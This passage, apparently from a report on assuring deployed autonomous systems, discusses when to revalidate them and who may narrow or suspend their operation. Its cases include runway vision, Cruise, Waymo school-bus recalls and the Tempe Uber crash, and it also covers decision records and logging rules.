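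A clean record is also weak evidence if failures would have gone unnoticed. If the comparison with satellite positioning catches only half of the dangerous errors, a record with none detected puts an upper bound of 6/*n* on the true rate, and the developer needs 600,000 approaches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

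### When old evidence still counts

Few owners could collect 300,000 approaches again after every trigger. Often they don't need to, because the old evidence may still apply to conditions that haven't changed.

Suppose the runway system had completed 300,000 approaches without a failure, 15,000 (5%) of them in haze, before haze rose to 30% of approaches. In the worst case compatible with that record, all the risk is in haze, where the failure rate could be as high as 3/15,000, or one in 5,000. With haze on 30% of approaches, the overall failure rate could be about one in 17,000, six times the worst-case rate before haze increased.

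The developer doesn't have to repeat the approaches in clear air, because 285,000 is more than enough for conditions that now make up 70% of flying. To restore the claim of one in 100,000, it needs 90,000 clean approaches in haze, 75,000 more than it has. This holds only if nothing else has changed, including the thickness of the haze.

Conservative Bayesian inference can be useful when the conditions don't divide so neatly. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a complete prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the evidence. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the conservative method requires only the beliefs that the assessor can support. The assessor then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs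 and reports the least favourable result.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a driverless vehicle that stays the same while its city changes from winter to summer. Their numerical example has three starting beliefs:

- The assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000 in winter.
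- The assessor has the same confidence about summer.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total.

The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter data, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that these 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less, because no amount of it can prove that the vehicle fails no more often in summer than in winter.

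This is a sensible compromise between discarding the old record and counting it in full, but most of the confidence in the example comes from the starting beliefs. Without them, 200 clean scenarios would support the claim with only about 18% confidence. The assessor must therefore defend the 80% and the 90% as carefully as the driving data. The example also moves from harder conditions to easier ones. When haze becomes more common on runway approaches, the developer cannot claim that the new conditions are no worse, and should rely on separate counts for clear and hazy weather.

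An operator can also limit the risk while new evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys vehicles in stages and the growing record of safe operation supports stronger predictions. This seems well suited to a new city, where deploying the full fleet at once would expose it to untested conditions.

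### When a partial revalidation is enough

Testing only haze is a partial revalidation, which is defensible if engineers can identify which claims the trigger affects, explain why the others still hold, and test that explanation on a small sample. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change, with targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system if its core behaviour or exposure to hazards may have changed.

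The mammography trial is an example of a partial approach. Kelly and colleagues found that the model still ranked images well. In both the old and the new data, it had a 98% chance of scoring a breast with cancer above one without. The fault was in the threshold, so they reset it without retraining the model. In the following four weeks, the model recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10.0% at the second, while the first human readers recalled 4.7% at both.

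The adjustment helped, but recalls at the second service were still about twice the human rate. A higher threshold can also lead to more missed cancers, and the whole trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity. Even a partial revalidation has to measure both false recalls and missed cancers.

The same remedy would have been harder to defend for the sepsis model. Raising its threshold from 6 to 10 would have reduced alerts, but if fever no longer indicated sepsis as it had in the training data, the remaining alerts could still have been for the wrong patients. The hospital would have needed to check the model against new cases of sepsis before relying on it again.

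### Fixed intervals or events?

The strongest reason to revalidate at fixed intervals is that it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem first. A yearly review takes place even if the monitor has failed, the nurses are too busy to report problems, or the airline would rather not know about them. It also gives the owner a deadline for collecting labels, a task that otherwise tends to be postponed. Aviation already does this with pilots, whose ratings expire even if nobody has seen them fly badly.

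However, scheduled reviews are poor protection against sudden change. If Michigan had reviewed its sepsis model every January, the January 2020 review would have found nothing, and the next would have come nine months after the nurses' complaints. More frequent reviews would catch changes sooner, but each one costs money and needs enough new cases to be informative. Kelly and colleagues found that the women attending screening varied so much from week to week that drift was difficult to detect.

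Event triggers respond faster and indicate what to test, but they can miss slow change, which may never produce an event. If the sepsis model from 2008–2010 declined steadily, the share of septic patients it missed rose by about one percentage point a year. Few hospitals would notice that, and even a yearly review would miss it if the reviewers compared each year only with the one before. They should compare every result with the original validation so that they can see the cumulative loss.

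The two approaches therefore work best together. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends combining indirect signals with periodic revalidation on new groups of patients. It also warns that a stable average can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients, so both kinds of check should report results by group.

The runway system could reasonably have a full review every year or every 200,000 approaches, whichever comes first. The count of approaches matters because a fleet that doubles in size makes errors twice as fast. The review should cover every season, since summer records alone might not show the effects of winter haze. If an event occurs between reviews, the tests it affects should be run early, but the full review should stay on schedule. Otherwise a developer that runs frequent small revalidations might never re-examine the assumptions that no event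 has called into question.

Even when revalidation is triggered promptly, it can take a long time. At 200,000 approaches a year with 30% in haze, collecting the 75,000 extra hazy approaches would take 15 months. The system can record its estimates with the display off, so this need not put anyone at risk. But somebody has to decide whether pilots may use the display in haze during those 15 months, and an airline that has paid for it may not want to turn it off.

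## Who may narrow or stop operation, and do they use the power?

The airline could forbid pilots to use the display in haze, instead of letting them use it as before or turning it off for 15 months. This would be scope narrowing, which means restricting where, when or for what people may use a system that stays in service. Haze affects 30% of approaches. Banning the display on those approaches would prevent 300 of every 370 errors, and pilots could still use it on the other 70%.

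### From closer watching to suspension

Several responses lie between normal use and withdrawal.

| Response | Example | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Engineers read the runway system's log daily instead of weekly | Staff time | Errors continue in the meantime |
| Lower speed or authority | A driverless car halves its speed, or an automatic landing system becomes a display | Slower trips, or more work for the pilot | The system still misreads the scene |
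| Excluded places, hours or weather | Robotaxis stay off freeways | Lost trips and longer routes | Somebody must recognise the boundary in time |
| Mandatory human approval | A remote worker must confirm that a car may pass a stopped bus | Delay and wages | The worker may be wrong |
| Suspension | A hospital turns off its sepsis alerts | The system's whole benefit | The replacement may be worse |

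Slowing the vehicle in the braking example from 20 m/s to 10 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 46 m to 13 m. Excluding places can affect the service more than it first appears. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could significantly change a robotaxi's routes, the length of its rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft.

Narrowing a system's operation is usually safer than stopping it if the fault occurs only in conditions that somebody can recognise beforehand, and if people would otherwise use something more dangerous. Those conditions can be difficult to recognise. If pilots identify only 80% of hazy approaches as hazy, 60 of the 300 errors remain.

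After the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which fast roads might flood. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes these limits as an interim remedy. The limits did not prevent the later incident in Atlanta, because the street flooded before officials issued any of the weather alerts that Waymo relied on, according to Carscoops. Waymo then suspended service in several cities.

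Suspending operation is better than narrowing it if the regulator can't trust the information it receives, or if nobody knows what caused a failure and so can't say which conditions are safe. But a sudden stop can be dangerous. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road. Unless it is dangerous to keep driving, a suspension order should let each car finish its trip or return to its depot.

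### Four holders of the power

A suspension right is the recognised power to stop a system's operation until conditions are met. The four possible holders differ in what they can stop and what they know.

| Holder | What it can stop | What it knows best | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a pilot | One flight or trip | The situation at hand | Delay, and blame for a false alarm |
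| Deploying organisation, such as an airline or hospital | All use at its own sites | Local incidents and complaints | It has paid for the system and may depend on it |
| Developer | Every copy | The design and the fleet's records | Lost sales and reputation |
| Regulator | Every copy in its jurisdiction | What others report to it | Criticism for stopping a useful product |

A hospital committee paused Michigan's sepsis alerts, which used a model that an outside company had developed. A robotaxi service may have no such separation between developer and operator. Waymo develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, and the cars have no driver. It holds every power in the table except the regulator's powers and the passenger's ability to end a ride.

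The EU AI Act gives duties to three of the four holders. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. Under Article 20, a provider that suspects its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authority.

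Article 79 covers cases where companies don't act. A national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company's response is inadequate, the authority can restrict or ban the system. These duties have not started yet. They leave "reason to consider" undefined, so a hospital that wants to keep a useful model could wait a long time before deciding it has such a reason.

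### From a pilot's report to an airworthiness directive

European aviation has an established procedure for turning reports from service into compulsory action:

1. A pilot or mechanic reports an occurrence that could endanger an aircraft, normally within 72 hours. The airline has another 72 hours to send the report to the authority.
2. The company that holds the design approval collects and analyses such reports from every operator. If it identifies a possible unsafe condition, it must tell EASA within 72 hours.
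3. The company investigates and proposes a correction.
4. EASA decides whether the aircraft has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others. If so, it issues an airworthiness directive, which specifies the aircraft affected, the action required and the deadline.
5. Operators must carry out the action by the deadline if they want to keep flying the aircraft.

A directive can narrow operation instead of stopping it. In December 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred certain landings that relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wherever official notices warned of interference from new 5G transmitters. The altimeters had not changed, so the directive shows that a regulator of fixed products can respond when only their surroundings change.

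The procedure still depends on somebody deciding to act. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people after conventional flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive about how pilots should respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left uncorrected. A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA earned nothing from sales of the aircraft and had estimated the danger itself, so independence and information don't guarantee that a regulator will stop operation in time.

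### Recalls and permits on the road

In the United States, NHTSA oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer has to remedy a safety defect. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update, and the recall doesn't by itself take the cars off the road. States can decide whether driverless cars may operate, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits.

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists only two companies that the DMV had sanctioned this way, Pony.ai and Cruise. In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV and Cruise agreed that Cruise would voluntarily halve its fleet, and the service continued.

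California's DMV can now limit an autonomous vehicle company's fleet size, hours, area, road types, speed or weather, or require a test driver in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary exclusion zone. Companies must direct their cars to leave such a zone within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

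Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicles drive and lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also criminalises withholding or falsifying certain safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government says it aims to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so companies are not yet subject to most of these powers.

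UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, already requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. A broader UN regulation on automated driving would extend in-service monitoring and reporting to other systems. The UN's vehicle-rules forum scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. New regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one would not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027, even if it passed that vote. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations.

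### What Cruise showed the regulator

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, a fallback meant to make the car safe after a collision, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph with the pedestrian still underneath.

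Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another agency, which Bloomberg News identifies as NHTSA. The DMV then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason matters as much as the first, because a regulator needs to be able to rely on the company's account of what a car did in order to define safe limits for it. Cruise told KQED that it was studying how its cars should respond to "this kind of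 extremely rare event". Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless service in other states.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still. The company estimated that, without the software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Staff had intended to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but poor internet connections interfered with playback at some meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude towards officials. They did not find that Cruise had set out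 to deceive regulators.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and to report to the agency on its operations for at least two years. In November, it admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

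To regain its permits, Cruise had to show the California DMV that it had fixed the problems behind the suspension. It could request a hearing within five days, but the request would not lift the order. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that a suspension has no set length. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

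This case gives good reason to doubt that companies will stop operating voluntarily. Cruise had the video, and many of its employees knew what it showed, but it kept carrying passengers for three weeks. The regulator also depended heavily on luck, because the DMV might not have asked for the rest of the video if another agency hadn't mentioned it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, by contrast, kept its service running throughout the repair for its school-bus recall. It explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as an obstruction and drive on while children might still be crossing.

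| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records what it later identifies as the first such event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair across the fleet |
| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop during school-bus hours |
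| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles, all already updated |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another stopped school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA questions whether the repair worked |

The eight weeks between the first event and the completed repair are short by the standards of aircraft certification. But at NHTSA's estimate of about two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

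The Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have removed about eight hours of operation on each school day. In an email for NHTSA's defects office, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, but did not order it to stop.

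Waymo refused, according to the district's spokesman in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But by 1 December the district had recorded a 20th violation, which it said came after the update.

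The pass in January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, reports that the empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software repair that made the car more likely to wait could not correct that answer. The incident shows that human approval is a weak restriction if the person approving can make the same mistake.

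Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's claim that people often break this rule. But each of those drivers decided separately, while one software fault can affect every car in a fleet.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was inadequate, and later incidents may have other causes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

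It would have been safer for Waymo to pause during school hours in November 2025. The hazard was limited to known hours, the possible victims were children, and Waymo had little evidence yet that the repair worked on real streets. If it considered the district's hours too broad, it could have offered to avoid bus routes at pick-up times.

### Will those who profit stop?

Waymo has twice restricted its own freeway driving, which is evidence that a company may give up revenue without being forced to, although Waymo's refusal in Austin suggests otherwise. Waymo describes both restrictions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It imposed the first in April 2026, after six events in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the second on 19 May, the day after seven cars drove between cones into active construction lanes in the San Francisco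 Bay Area.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) explains that the DMV modified the permit, so Waymo could continue on other streets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

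Waymo has stopped profitable service several times, and quickly. But it may have resumed too soon, since incursions recurred after the April measures and again after the June repair. A company loses money every day it pauses service, so it has a reason to accept the first plausible repair. Other companies may behave differently from Waymo, whose owner, Alphabet, can afford a pause better than a small firm whose investors are waiting for results.

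The DMV acted within six days of the first November incident, compared with 22 days in the Cruise case. The new power to ban only freeway driving may have helped, because it let the DMV respond to the hazard without ending the whole service. Waymo's earlier incursions probably also made the decision easier.

Regulators often learn of a problem too late or by accident. NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with a media report (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Under California's earlier rules, a company with a deployment permit did not have to give the DMV crash data, and the DMV learned of cars stranded in traffic only from social media and the news. The new rules require companies to report crashes, system failures and stranded cars. Police can also issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer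 saw a clear danger of injury.

The Austin district did better because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, so it didn't depend on Waymo for evidence. But it had no power to stop the cars. Regulators could correct this by requiring a company to answer such a request with data within a few days, and by deciding the matter themselves if the two sides disagree.

### When stopping costs lives

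Companies reply that needless suspensions can also hurt people. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and that two independent analyses support its claim to be safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

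Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have a fifth as many, in line with Waymo's claims. If a fleet that drives two million miles a week stopped completely, and its passengers made the same journeys in human-driven cars, there would be about six more injury crashes a week. A regulator should take that increase seriously.

A narrow restriction does much less harm. If Austin accounts for 100,000 of those miles and a third of them fall in school-bus hours, stopping during those hours would lead to about one extra injury crash every nine weeks. That estimate is probably too high, because some passengers would take a bus or travel later. The argument from lives saved is therefore strong against stopping a whole fleet for a local fault, but it was weak against the Austin request. An average safety record is also poor evidence of how the cars behave around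 school buses, because driving near them is a tiny share of the total.

Likewise, if a hospital turns off a classifier that catches melanomas its doctors miss, some patients will get a later diagnosis. The hospital should compare the faulty system with what its doctors would do without it, given how many specialists are available.

### Returning to service

A decision to return cars to service should start with the cause of the failure. The Phoenix cars missed closure signs, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to other hazards. A repair for one of these failures may not correct the other. The developer should test the repair on the original events and on different examples of the same hazard, and check that it hasn't created a new hazard, as the August 2025 release did when it caused the school-bus fault.

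The people responsible should also decide, before they see the results, how much evidence they need. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters at most one construction zone in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to pass about 3,000 different zones without an incursion. If 1,000 cars pass the same well-marked site safely, that counts as closer to one success than to 1,000, because they all run the same software. Waymo can collect some of this evidence in its current freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

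The system should then return in stages, with a rule for stopping again. For example, Waymo could resume on a few freeways at night only after succeeding there by day, and any entry into an active zone could restore the restriction without waiting for a committee to meet. Pony.ai's return was a simple version of this. The DMV stopped its driverless testing after a crash in 2021, and when the company got its permit back the following year, it had to keep a safety driver in the car.

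The FAA set stricter conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service. When it lifted the grounding after 20 months, it required new software, wiring changes and simulator training for pilots. It also inspected each newly built aircraft itself before certifying it, a task it had previously delegated to Boeing. The long delay was expensive, but the FAA had good reason to stop relying on Boeing's approval.

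Who should sign off on a system's return to operation depends on who stopped it and what happened. If a company paused voluntarily after an event that hurt nobody, its head of safety could sign, as long as the regulator receives the evidence first and has time to object. The regulator should sign, after an independent review, if somebody was seriously hurt, the regulator imposed the restriction, or the same fault has returned after a repair. The signatory's pay should not depend on the return date in either case. The California DMV intends to take the second approach with Waymo. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it decides whether they may return.

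The runway display would need three signatures before pilots could use it in haze again. The developer's safety manager would confirm that the 75,000 extra hazy approaches met the limit agreed beforehand. EASA would lift the restriction after checking the records, including those for approaches where the system gave no output. The airline's head of training would confirm that its pilots could still land in haze without the display.

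## Can a decision be traced from sensor to consequence?

All three people who sign would rely on records of those hazy approaches. If the display was wrong during one of the approaches, they would need a decision record to find out why. A decision record connects every step from the camera to the landing.

All four views of validation depend on such a record, because one accident can have several causes that need different repairs. Suppose an aircraft lands on the grass after the display showed a wrong position. If the lens was dirty, it needs cleaning. If the model misread a clear image, it needs retraining, and if the monitor accepted an output it should have rejected, it needs new limits. The pilot may need training, or the rudder may have jammed. Without a linked record, an assessor could re-examine the wrong part, and the developer could retrain a model that was working properly. The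 pilot could also take the blame for a software fault, because the pilot's action is the easiest to see.

### A record for one runway output

The table fills in a record for the aircraft 2,000 m from the runway in thin haze, using illustrative numbers.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | 14:32:07.4, from the satellite clock | In what order did things happen? |
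| Input | Full camera image, and the cropped version the model received | What did the model have to work with? |
| Sensor health | No camera fault; same lens since the last calibration | Was the sensor working? |
| ODD status | By satellite, 2,000 m out and on the centreline; wings level; haze not measured | Was the system within its design conditions? |
| Model and configuration | Model 3.2, calibration file 17, monitor limits 5 | Which exact software was running? |
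| Output and confidence | 35 m left of the centreline; confidence 0.91 | What did the model get wrong, and how confident was it? |
| Monitor verdict | Accepted, with each monitor's score | Could the monitor have caught the error? |
| Reviewer | "35 m left" on the display from 14:32:07.5; pilot starts turning right at 14:32:09.0 | What did the pilot see and do? |
| Command | Controls moved for a 5° bank to the right | What did the pilot tell the aircraft to do? |
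| Physical result | 25 m right of the centreline at 14:32:17; go-around; no damage | What happened? |

Satellite positioning put the aircraft on the centreline, so the output was wrong by 35 m. The camera was working. If the developer runs the stored image through model 3.2 and gets the same position, the fault is in the model or in the steps that prepare its input. Naveed and colleagues warn that errors in those steps can reach a working model undetected, which is why the record needs the image from both before and after them. The monitor did not detect the error. The pilot turned 1.5 seconds after the position appeared, probably because of the display, although a correction for wind would look the same in the record.

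The ODD entry is the weakest. Nobody measured the haze, so an investigator would have to check the airport's weather report to find out whether the system should have been in use.

The times come from several computers, and their clocks have to agree. If the display's clock ran two seconds fast, the log would show the position appearing at 14:32:09.5, after the pilot had started to turn. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the display could not have caused the turn. Rao and colleagues name logging across distributed equipment as one of the challenges of monitoring AI systems.

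### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The table follows the reconstruction in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

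| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | The driver looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects the pedestrian while the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; the software predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | The software again predicts no movement |
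| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | The prediction alternates too |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It predicts no movement |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | It predicts travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay before any braking begins |
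| About 1 | Bicycle | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The driver takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits her at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The problem was the software's labels, not the sensors. Radar detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 m ahead, more than twice the stopping distance from a similar speed in the earlier braking example. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared, so it never recognized that she was walking across the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

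Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact.

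Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian. When the delay began, labelling errors had already wasted more than four seconds, and she was about 22 m from the car, which was travelling at 43 mph. Uber's software limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

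### Which causes needed other evidence

The log showed what the software did. Investigators needed Uber's description of the design to learn why a changed label erased the record of the pedestrian's movements and why the car waited to respond. They needed further evidence to trace the other steps from sensor to consequence.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the driver looking? | Video from a camera facing her | Down for five of the last six seconds |
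| Was she using the car's tablet, as she told investigators? | The tablet's log | She had not touched it for 19 minutes |
| What was she watching? | Streaming companies' records, which police obtained | Her account streamed a television show throughout the drive |
| Could she have seen the pedestrian? | A test at the site at night | A police officer could see a stand-in from 194 m |
| Did the car move as Uber's log indicated? | Volvo's own control modules | The two sets of data agreed |
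| Would Volvo's emergency braking have helped? | Volvo's simulation | It avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations |

The streaming records alone don't prove that the driver was watching the show, but together with the video they are strong evidence. The simulation is less reliable because Volvo ran it and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the car had no record of what Volvo's system would have done.

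A recording can also be misleading about what a driver could have seen. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward-facing video only about two seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that visibility at the site was much better than in the video. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the driver took the wheel. This made little difference with only 0.2 seconds left, but it could matter a great deal in another crash. A decision record therefore needs separate fields for the command and the physical result.

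The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers. Investigators could not have found Uber's failings in any vehicle log. They learned from the company that it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and that it infrequently checked videos of its drivers.

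Those videos could have prevented the crash, but the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed the driver's recordings before it happened. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. An automatic alarm for long glances away from the road would have been more useful that evening than a complete set of recordings.

### What the law requires people to keep

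The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and oversee its operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to log, so companies have to decide based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Only for remote biometric identification does Article 12 list the minimum contents: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

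Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, gives deployers the same duty. Both apply only to logs under their control. If a hospital uses a classifier on the developer's server, the developer may hold the model's output while the hospital holds the doctor's decision. Each could keep its own records for six months without having to link them to the other's.

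These duties, like the EU AI Act's other high-risk duties, do not apply yet. Under the Act's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they won't apply directly to vehicles or aviation, which have their own recorders.

| Rule or device | What it records | How long the data last | What an investigator would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Usually at least six months | Depends on what the company chose to log |
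| Data storage system for automated driving, under UN Regulation 157 | When the automation starts, stops, asks the driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | Images, labels and predictions |
| Flight data recorder on a large airliner | Height, speed, control positions and many other measurements | At least the last 25 hours | Camera images and a model's internal values |

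The UN recorder mainly helps establish whether the car or the driver was in control. In Tempe it would have confirmed that the software was driving until just before impact, but it would not have recorded the changing labels. A flight recorder covers far more of the machine's physical behaviour and can survive a crash, but many light aircraft, the kind Daedalean developed its runway system for, don't have to carry one.

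Recording standards are becoming somewhat more demanding. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash data in ordinary cars' event recorders from five to 20 seconds. A five-second recording would have missed the first detection in Tempe. International standards bodies have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI logging that could make duties like those in Article 12 more specific.

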